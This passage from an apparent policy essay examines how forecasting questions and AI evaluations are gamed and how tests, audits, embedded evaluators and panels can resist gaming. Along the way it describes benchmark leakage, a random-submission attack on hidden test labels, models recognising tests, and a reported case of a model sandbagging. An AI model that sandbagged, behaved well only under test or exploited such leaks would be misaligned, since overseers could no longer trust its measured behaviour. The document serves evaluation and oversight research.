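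One remedy is to make the contract conditional, so that traders bet on whether an incident will happen if the regulator does nothing, and all bets are annulled if the regulator acts. If traders bet according to what they believed, the price would then be 30 cents. But the regulator acts whenever the price is above 20 cents, so nobody loses money by pushing it above that level, and a competitor could do so just to burden the developer. To make such bets risky, the regulator would sometimes have to leave a model alone despite a high price. A government seems unlikely to agree to that for a model it has reason to think dangerous.

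### Questions that suit the platform

Platforms choose most of the questions and earn more when people trade more. Polymarket's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by July 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026). Gil reports that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category had grown by 500% and was heading for $1.1 billion a year.

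A question that settles soon frees traders' money for another bet. If traders put the same $10,000 into a new question each week, they stake $520,000 over a year, compared with $10,000 if they leave it in one year-long question. This is one reason to ask which AI model is best on 13 June and again on 20 June, even though a week seldom changes anything that matters for AI risk.

Traders also prefer questions that settle soon. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening before 2030, but the market price implies 8%. A trader can buy No shares for 92 cents that are worth 95 cents on average, a gain of 3.3%. If the market takes four years to settle, that is about 0.8% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. The same error in a market that settles next week would earn 3.3% in a week. Errors in long-range prices can therefore persist even after well-informed people notice them.

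A single resolution source makes questions cheap to settle. Nobody has to argue about which of two conflicting pages is right. But the choice of source and its settings then decides what the question is about, as the leaderboard contracts illustrate. Chatbot Arena can display scores with "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, which may win votes without making an answer better. Polymarket's rules changed from one contract to the next:

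| Contract | Style control | Rule for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Top company on 30 September 2025 | Off | First company in alphabetical order |
| Top company on 31 October 2025 | On | First company in alphabetical order |
| Highest score by 31 December 2025 | Off | A tie for first place counts as Yes |
| Best model on 20 June 2026 | Off | Unrounded score, then model name in alphabetical order |

The September and October rules, both reproduced by Struct, look almost identical, but September's used scores without style control and October's used scores with it. If one company's model led by 4 points without style control and trailed by 5 with it, that company would win the September contract and lose the October one, even if the models and votes stayed the same. Someone who plotted the monthly prices to track which company led in AI would then mistake the new rule for a change in the lead. The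 October rule was reasonable, since style control had become the leaderboard's default setting.

The alphabetical rule is a harmless way to settle a bet, but it has nothing to do with AI. Under the September rule, a tie between Google and xAI would go to Google. If the gap between two evenly matched models varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the leaderboard rounds scores to whole points, they will tie about 8% of the time. Google would then win 54% of the time and xAI 46%. Someone who read the price as a measure of the companies' prospects would wrongly conclude that Google was ahead.

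The December rule, also from Struct, avoids this by letting every company that ties for first place resolve Yes. The rules in Struct's *Best AI model on June 20?* compare unrounded scores first, so alphabetical order is much less likely to decide the winner. They also fix the list of models when the market opens, so a model released during the week can win only as "Other". These sensible changes make it clearer who wins the bet, but they don't make the answer more useful to someone worried about AI.

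### Questions that suit the reader

One simple way to choose informative questions is to estimate how far each answer would move a forecaster's view, on average. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 5% chance that independent testers will catch a model copying itself to avoid shutdown, and that this would raise her estimate to 40%. If they don't, her estimate should fall to about 8.4%. The average shift is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1.6, or about 3 percentage points. Learning which company leads a leaderboard might move her estimate by a tenth of a point.

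The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding questions of the first kind. Its *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting). Interviewers asked them which events in the coming years would most change their view of the risk, and how one event would alter the chance of the next. The answers can be drawn as a branching diagram. The interviews produced 75 questions.

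Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The institute found that, on average, the new questions that would settle by 2030 were nine times as informative as the AI questions that had attracted the most activity on two forecasting platforms. This supports the suspicion that a question's popularity is a poor guide to its value.

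This evidence is early, though, and comes from only eight forecasters. The measure depends on what they expected to learn from an event, which may differ from how they would react if it happened. Nobody can check their estimates against the outcome until 2100. Nine times a very small amount may also be small, and in the institute's project with worried and sceptical forecasters, even the best questions were expected to close little of the gap between the two groups.

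The more informative questions are also less profitable for a platform. Many concern unlikely events several years away, so they tie up traders' money and give them little reason to trade in the meantime. Some depend on whether a model really resisted shutdown or caused an accident, and a panel of judges might have to decide that because it can't be looked up on a leaderboard. The institute had to recruit people to answer its questions, and any sponsor who wants such forecasts will probably have to pay for them directly.

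## Secret, renewed and randomised tests

Even a well-chosen forecasting question loses much of its value if developers can prepare for the exact test that settles it. Manheim describes three ways to stop people from tailoring their behaviour to a metric:

| Strategy | Gaming it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: only the tester knows the metric | Training on the questions or tuning a model to them | Outsiders cannot check the test, and secrets leak |
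| Randomisation: chance decides what counts | Putting all the effort into the part that counts | Results are noisier and can seem unfair |
| Post-hoc specification: the tester settles the metric after developers have acted | Preparing for any particular metric | The tester can pick the metric that gives the answer it wants |

These strategies work best when developers understand the goal but not the details of the metric. A company that knows a regulator will test for deception, but not in which scenarios, has a good reason to make its model more honest in general. If it doesn't know what the regulator cares about, the test gives it no reason to improve anything in particular.

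### Who can see a private test

Test makers often keep only part of a test secret. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games from ARC Prize, has public, semi-private and fully private sets. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to score commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so the developers could in principle keep copies of the tasks. The fully private tasks are for competition entries, which run without internet access on machines the entrants don't control. This setup protects the tasks best, but ARC Prize can use it to score a company's model only if the company hands the model over.

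Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the public could see only a few sample problems from FrontierMath, while OpenAI could see all 300 questions it had commissioned except a holdout set of 50. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about its partnership with OpenAI.

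OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader urged Epoch AI to get this in writing. OpenAI staff also denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, the model whose score had drawn attention to the benchmark. A developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by seeing which kinds of problem its model fails and collecting similar ones. In January 2025, the project's lead wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the holdout set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had used that set, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had kept the agreement.

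Manheim warns that secret tests gradually become known through repeated use, which is why schools write new exams every year. Some AI tests have a similar problem, including Terminal-Bench, which grades computer tasks with checks hidden from the model while it works. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that output from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, included grading rules missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for an earlier model, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody, its answer included the exact range that the hidden checks required for each of the four voices.

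Some of these cases may be innocent, because a model might guess conventional voice ranges from its knowledge of music, and an automatic judge made the counts. In an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain by guessing.

### Errors that few people can find

Secrecy also means fewer people can check a test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, about 18 months after OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the full set.

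If a third of a test's answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 67%. A forecasting question on whether any model will reach 70% would then stay at No until someone corrected the test, however good the models became. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page on the news aggregator Backlist, the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Questions about which model leads would therefore have been less affected by the errors than questions about reaching a fixed score.

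Publishing a test does not guarantee that anyone will find its errors quickly. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in them long after developers had started advertising their scores. A test maker can get much of the benefit of public checking by paying a few outside experts to solve the hidden questions without seeing the answers.

### How scores reveal a hidden test

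A developer can learn about a hidden test without seeing any questions if the tester reports a score for every attempt. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes/no questions, and the developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half of these will score slightly above 50% by luck, averaging about 50.6%. The developer keeps those sets and, for each question, chooses the answer that most of them gave. The combined answers will score about 61% on this test, although they would score about 50% on any new one.

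Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a defence for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, a series of submissions might look like this:

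| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 71 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 71 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 72 |

The participant cannot tell that the second submission was better than the first, or that the fourth was worse than the third, and the attack with random answers needs this information. Among 1,000 random submissions, the best score so far improves only about seven times, and even less often by a useful margin, so the participant can identify only a handful of the lucky submissions.

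Blum and Hardt compare the worst-case error of the published best score under the two systems. The formulas use k for the number of submissions and n for the number of hidden questions, and leave out constant factors.

| | Ordinary feedback | The Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | At least √(k/n) | At most (log k / n)^(1/3) |
| Effect of going from 100 to 10,000 submissions | Multiplies the error by 10 | Multiplies the error by about 1.3 |

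The Ladder's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but its guarantee improves more slowly than usual as the test gets longer. Halving the error bound takes eight times as many questions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n) for k submissions and n questions, which leaves some room to improve on the Ladder.

They also give a version that sets the margin from the data, so that nobody has to choose it in advance. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, ordinary feedback soon gave scores far above the true ones, while this version's scores stayed within the range that luck would explain. They then applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting. A determined participant could therefore inflate scores under ordinary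 feedback, but the competition suggests that ordinary participants may not.

Extra accounts weaken the defence if each account has its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that submits 27 private variants under different names, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, would be similar to a participant with 27 accounts.

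The Ladder also suits a competition better than a safety test. It tracks the best submission so far, so the published score would not change if a developer's next model behaved worse than its last. A safety tester could keep a separate record for each released model and use the Ladder only for versions submitted during development.

### Replacing the questions

Test makers can also write new questions of the same kind and check whether scores on them match the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image-recognition models. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the workers who labelled them the original instructions.

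Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. The model that scored highest on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new test. AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

The newest models' scores fell slightly less than those of older models, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If tuning to the old photographs had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after years of tuning on the same test. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost exactly the original scores by choosing only the easiest of the new photographs. They concluded that the new test was probably a little harder, despite their efforts to copy the old one. A lower score on renewed questions is therefore not enough to show that anyone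 gamed the old test.

Contamination can also cause a language model's score to fall when a test is renewed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and on new problems of the same type. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The leading models showed little or no drop.

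In a larger replication, *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn existing questions into small programs. For a question about someone who has 5 apples and gives away 2, the model would write a template with blanks for the names and numbers, a generator that fills them in, and a program that computes the answer. One template can produce as many new questions as the tester wants. The study tested 16 models on problems from GSM8K, the AIME (a mathematics competition for American secondary school students), and Beyond-AIME (a hard, less widely used set).

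| Source | Average on original questions | Average on new versions | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 of 16 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the AIME results to the models' familiarity with the problems. GSM8K is also familiar, but so easy that models don't need to remember the answers, and the small change on Beyond-AIME suggests that rewriting alone does not make hard questions harder. Scores also dropped about twice as much on the older AIME problems, which had circulated for longer, as on the newer ones. This pattern held when Cheng and colleagues used other language models to write the programs.

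The exact size of the drop is less certain. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so 14 points is about four problems, and part of the drop could come from a few new versions that happened to be harder. The published margin of error reflects differences between models, not the choice of problems.

The old and new rankings on AIME 2024 were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). But GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise, because the correlation on GSM8K was only 0.71 even though the average there hardly changed.

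*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows how misleading a ranking can be when one model has seen much more of a test than its rivals. It examines base models, which have had pretraining but none of the later stages of training. When the researchers let Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base keep writing after it had answered a question, it often continued with other questions from the same test and their answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K in this way, and it copied a spelling mistake from a coding test. This suggests that Baidu's training data contained the test files, though the company may not have put them there on purpose.

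Among four models, ERNIE had the highest average over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When the researchers marked as wrong every question it had reproduced, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. That rule is too harsh to measure ability, because a model might have solved some of those questions anyway. The published figures for GSM8K imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the reproduced questions and about 86% of the others, but it may also have memorised some of the others without reproducing them. Its real ability on GSM8K could therefore lie almost anywhere between the reported 91% and the adjusted 17%, and only new questions would narrow the range.

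New questions are cheap to produce if a program can compute the answers. Cheng and colleagues spent about $100 to convert all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about $11 for each AIME problem. Experts accepted all 220 of the new competition questions they checked. But no program can decide in this way whether a model deceived a user, so tests of behaviour are harder to renew. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for risks defined in advance, using set triggers such as known prompts for getting round a model's safeguards. They recommend tests that resist leakage.

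The safest course is to use each set of questions only once. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) borrows this idea from the one-time pad, a cipher key used for a single message. Model rankings on two of its three kinds of private question correlated with Chatbot Arena's rankings at up to 0.70. This suggests the questions measure something relevant, though Chatbot Arena has its own problems. Because each new test uses different questions, tracking a trend requires running older models on it too. This is impossible when developers have withdrawn those models, as they sometimes do.

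### Random tests and random audits

A regulator with ten tests of similar quality can draw one at random after a developer has finished its model. If gaming would raise the score on a single test by 20 points, a developer that games one of the ten gains 2 points on average. Averaging the scores from all ten would also limit the gain to 2 points, but the regulator would have to run ten tests instead of one. A single test gives a noisier result, however. Some tests are also harder than others, so to be fair, every developer assessed in the same round should get the same one.

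Random audits can also deter gaming when a developer runs a known test itself. An auditor might repeat some of these tests with new questions. Suppose gaming is worth 10 to the developer, in millions of dollars for instance, and every audit of a gamed test leads to a penalty of 50. If the probability of an audit is p, a developer that games the test gains 10 − 50p on average. An honest one gains nothing. Gaming stops paying when 50p is greater than 10, or in general when

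audit probability × penalty > gain

The regulator therefore has to audit more than 20% of the tests. At 10%, gaming would still earn 5 on average, and at 30% it would lose 5. The required rate changes if audits are less reliable or the penalty is different:

| Situation | Share of tests to audit |
|---|---|
| Every audit detects gaming, and the penalty is 50 | More than 20% |
| The developer also loses the 10 it gained | More than 17% |
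| Audits detect only half of the gaming | More than 40% |
| Audits detect half, and also wrongly find gaming in 10% of honest tests | More than 50% |
| Every audit detects gaming, but the penalty is 8 | No rate is enough |

Renewing a test creates a serious risk of false accusations, because scores can fall on new questions even if nobody gamed the old ones, as the ImageNet replication shows. An auditor that treated every fall as gaming would punish honest developers. It could reduce this risk by comparing a model's fall with those of other developers' models on the same new questions.

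A higher penalty lets the regulator audit fewer tests, but does not reduce honest developers' average loss. In the example with false accusations, they lose 2.5 on average if the regulator audits half of the tests. If it raises the penalty to 500 and audits only 5%, the average loss is still 2.5, but it falls on a few developers who each pay 500. A small fine may fail to deter gaming even if an audit is certain. For example, a $1 million fine will not deter a company if gaming a test saves it a delay worth $100 million.

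### Fixing a test without revealing it

Post-hoc specification goes further than a random draw, because the tester decides what to count after seeing what developers did. The tester might drop a test that several developers had clearly trained for. Manheim warns that such decisions can simply justify a conclusion the tester had already reached. He suggests limiting them to part of the metric, such as the weights of different tests, and having someone who is not directly involved make them.

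Even this much freedom is a problem for a forecasting question. Forecasters cannot estimate the chance that a model will pass if they don't know what counts as passing, and whoever makes the choice could decide who wins the bets. But if the resolution criterion includes the full test, developers can train for it.

A cryptographic commitment is a compromise. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns any computer file into a short string of characters. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find another file that gives the same string.

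The tester puts the test questions, answers, scoring rules and harness settings into a file and publishes the file's hash when the forecasting question opens. Once the developer has finished the model, the tester runs the test and publishes the file. Anyone can then compute the file's hash, and if it matches the published one, the tester has not changed the test since the forecasting question opened.

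The file should also contain a long random number. Otherwise, if the tester chose one of 20 well-known tests, a developer could hash each one and see which matched.

Forecasters still need some idea of how hard the test is. The tester could publish a few sample questions and the scores of existing models. Sending the questions to a commercial model would expose them to its developer, so it would be safer to score models the tester can run on its own machines.

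A commitment prevents only changes to the test, so the forecasting question needs rules for several other problems:

- A tester could prepare 20 tests, publish a hash for each and later reveal the most convenient one. The question should therefore name a single hash.
- The tester might never publish the file. The question should state whether it then resolves No, is void, or presumes the worse result.
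- The test may contain errors, as FrontierMath did, and correcting the file would break the commitment. Outside reviewers could instead remove faulty questions under a rule announced in advance, before they see any model's answers.
- People who have seen the file know more than other traders, and could sell the questions to a developer. They should not be allowed to bet, and the tester should keep their number small.

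Publishing the file also uses up the test, because developers can then train on it. A tester with a large stock of questions can publish a separate hash for each one, draw 100 questions by public lottery after the developer has finished the model, and reveal only those. Manheim similarly suggests announcing in advance how a random choice will work and making the choice at the end, so that nobody can steer the result.

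### When the model recognises the test

Secrecy, new questions and random draws limit what a developer can know in advance, but they don't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. A new scenario can still look like a test, for example because it offers an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave.

Adding more secret scenarios does not help either. In the earlier example, a model that recognised most tests had a measured misbehaviour rate of 2% instead of 10%. A set of 10,000 new scenarios would still give about 2%, but with a smaller margin of error than a set of 100, so the wrong figure would look more certain. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero however often it misbehaved elsewhere.

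If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, an audit with new scenarios would still confirm the developer's figure, and a commitment would prove only that nobody had altered the test. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model cannot solve a hard problem just by recognising a test. It can still fail on purpose, and Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did. If a model scores the same on old and new questions, it probably did not rely on memorised answers, but it may have recognised both sets as tests.

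## Independent measurement, real-world outcomes and panels of judges

New questions and random draws do little good if the developer still chooses which version of a model to test, runs the test and writes the report. A more thorough change is to have someone else measure the model, or to replace test scores with evidence that is harder to manipulate, such as confirmed damage or a panel's verdict.

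### What outside testers can see

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports since 2023 on the abilities of particular models. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, which anyone can download and run. METR could buy access to a closed model after its release, but it needs the developer's permission to test the model earlier or to read its private reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers' money. But it also tests unreleased models by agreement, because no British law requires a company to hand one over.

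Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testers who have only the model also cannot check the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants to do this broader testing, but the part an unreleased model played in the attack supports the argument.

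### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. More than 100 people soon signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers asked that evaluators have full editorial control, do no other significant business with AI companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

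The companies were at first less generous in private. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares three of the arrangements, drawing on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. (Transluce is a non-profit research lab.)

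| Evaluator | Access | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data or model architecture | METR takes no payment | METR needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Accenture at Anthropic | More limited, at an early stage | Anthropic pays | More limited rights |
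| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI pays only for computing, equipment and workspace | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it does not meet the open letter's conditions. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, raises a similar doubt because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

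OpenAI's terms also fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not "employee-like", and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

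The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most to forecasters. Transluce will examine at least one such model and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but forecasters would still have no public result to settle a question about that model.

### What the access has produced

On 5 November, METR published the first results of its work inside Anthropic, which had begun in August, before the pledge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not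 yet released.

A question with a threshold of 1.8 would therefore have resolved No based on the system card and Yes based on METR's report. METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference doesn't show that the card was misleading. An outside evaluation also has the faults of any company measure it uses. METR relied on Anthropic's index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress.

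METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagrees with the company more directly. METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report and other internal data, so its doubt carries more weight than doubt from a critic who had read only the public version.

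Readers still can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. That is a serious reason, although the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR's conclusion could be used to resolve a forecasting question, but people who distrust METR have little reason to accept it.

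### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company to invite it back. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The Indian Express reports that they stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

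Smaller omissions can matter too. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison with a confidential draft. The comparison was about how OpenAI had responded to a request for clearer criteria for its capability thresholds. METR wrote that its conclusions did not change.

A company that chooses its evaluator also gains some influence over the result, much as it does on a leaderboard by choosing among private variants. Suppose five qualified evaluators would score a model's risk from 0 to 100, with scores that differ by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company could predict all five scores and chose the evaluator with the lowest, the published score would be about 12 points too low on average. A company can't predict scores that accurately, but it learns which evaluators are strict by working with them.

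Starting in 2028, Illinois will legally require companies to undergo audits, so they can no longer choose whether to let an auditor in. Such a requirement gives the public a better indicator only if companies can't pick the most lenient auditor and the findings are made public.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this plan, and one of the four claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Such claims make good forecasting questions because an evaluator can report that a claim holds, fails or remains untested. But a developer can make a claim easier to satisfy by wording it narrowly, so the evaluator should help write it.

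### Waiting for real damage

Damage, confirmed intrusions and insured losses are harder to fake than test scores. A developer can lower a model's rate of misbehaviour on a test with a few days of training, but it cannot undo a break-in at another company. The victim has its own records, and an insurer loses money if it accepts a false claim. These measures also avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, since the model is acting in the real world.

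Indicators based on real-world outcomes arrive late. Manheim draws on work about automated vehicles to distinguish leading measures, which are early proxies, from lagging ones, which have a closer causal link to the goal but may come too late to help. The delay is worse when the events are rare. If serious AI incidents happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of a year without one is 61%. If the rate doubles to one a year, that chance is still 37%, so a year without an incident is only weak evidence that the danger has not grown.

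Someone also has to notice the damage and trace it to an AI model, as the slow discovery of the Australian break-in shows. Insured losses leave out victims without a policy and attacks that a policy doesn't cover. If insurers began to exclude damage by AI agents, insured losses would fall even if the harm stayed the same.

People can agree that an incident happened and still dispute what it means. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California alleges that all 80 incidents in its case against OpenAI showed a "loss of control". A forecasting question would need a rule for deciding which of them count as loss of control, and OpenAI and the state's lawyers would probably write different rules.

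The amount of harm depends on how people use a model as well as on how it behaves. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, and hateful requests were almost three times as common in a sample of real conversations. Multiplying the two gives an estimated exposure of about 1 in 100,000 messages for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. A count of real harm already reflects how common each kind of request is, but it also rises when more people use an equally safe model.

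Outcome indicators have another weakness when people bet on them. A developer would find it hard to fake a serious intrusion, but a trader who holds Yes shares could cause one by attacking a real organisation. That would do more harm than heating a thermometer to win a bet on the temperature, which disturbs other people's data.

### Asking a panel to decide

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match skilled people across most intellectual work. It counts such AI as having arrived if a majority of the panel agrees that it exists. Manheim calls measures based on human judgement "soft metrics" and thinks combining them with numerical measures can reduce gaming.

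A panel can resist gaming that satisfies only the wording of a question, because it can consider the question's purpose. It could decide whether to count a score from a developer's own test harness, even if nobody had thought of harnesses when the question opened. It could also keep judging persuasion after OpenAI stopped grading it.

The standard may drift, though. As AI improves, people may stop being impressed by abilities that would once have settled the question. New members may read the definition differently from those they replace. One check is to ask each year's panel to judge the same set of old cases as well as the new one. If verdicts on the old cases change, the standard has probably moved.

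Persuasion is most likely to change a panel's result when its members are divided. Suppose 21 members vote independently and each has a 50% chance of voting Yes, so the chance of a Yes majority is also 50%. If a developer's presentation raises each member's chance to 60%, the chance of a Yes majority rises to 83%. The same 10-point increase has almost no effect on a panel that largely agrees. If it raises each member's chance from 10% to 20%, the chance of a Yes majority is still only about 0.1%.

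The organiser can exclude people who work for the developers or hold bets, and require panel members to judge written evidence before they discuss it. It should also publish the vote count. An 11–10 decision and a 20–1 decision both resolve Yes, but the narrow one reflects the panel's membership more than it reflects AI. Even with these precautions, forecasters are predicting what experts will agree on, which may be wrong.

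### Combining alarms and combining achievements

The right way to combine indicators depends on whether people want to push them up or down. Suppose three alarms should go off when a model is dangerous. The developer has a 50% chance of suppressing each one, independently of the others, and each has a 5% chance of going off when there is no danger.

| Alarms needed to trigger action | Real dangers missed | False alarms on safe models |
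|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 12.5% | 14% |
| At least two | 50% | 0.7% |
| All three | 87.5% | 0.01% |

When someone wants to keep the alarms silent, any one alarm should be enough to count as a warning, though this rule produces more false alarms. If one model in 20 is dangerous, a single alarm catches half of the dangerous models, and 34% of its warnings are correct. Acting on any one of the alarms catches 87.5% of the dangerous models, but only 24% of the warnings are correct. The rule is therefore reasonable for starting an investigation but too unreliable for imposing a large fine.

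For achievements that a developer wants to show, the rule should be the opposite, and a claim should have to pass every demonstration. If the developer had a 50% chance of faking each of three independent demonstrations, a false claim would pass at least one of them 87.5% of the time but all three only 12.5% of the time. Requiring all three would also reject some true claims, because a model that has the ability and passes each demonstration 90% of the time would pass all three only 73% of the time.

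These figures assume that the alarms fail independently. If a single action silences all three alarms half the time, they fail together as often as one alarm would fail alone. If a shared action silences all three in 30% of cases, and independent suppression raises each alarm's total failure rate to 50%, all three fail together 32% of the time. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat on every test.

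Keeping a model internal could be such an action. It would prevent customers from reporting problems, keep the model off public leaderboards and, under OpenAI's terms, stop Transluce from publishing its results. Three evaluators who all need the same company's permission are also less independent than they look. Better combinations include people with different sources of information, such as a developer, a government tester and the victims of attacks.

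### Giving a watched indicator less weight

A regulator that has only one gameable indicator can still reduce the reward for gaming it by giving it less weight than its predictive value suggests, as Frankel and Kartik (2022) advise for manipulable data. The regulator has to commit to that weight in advance.

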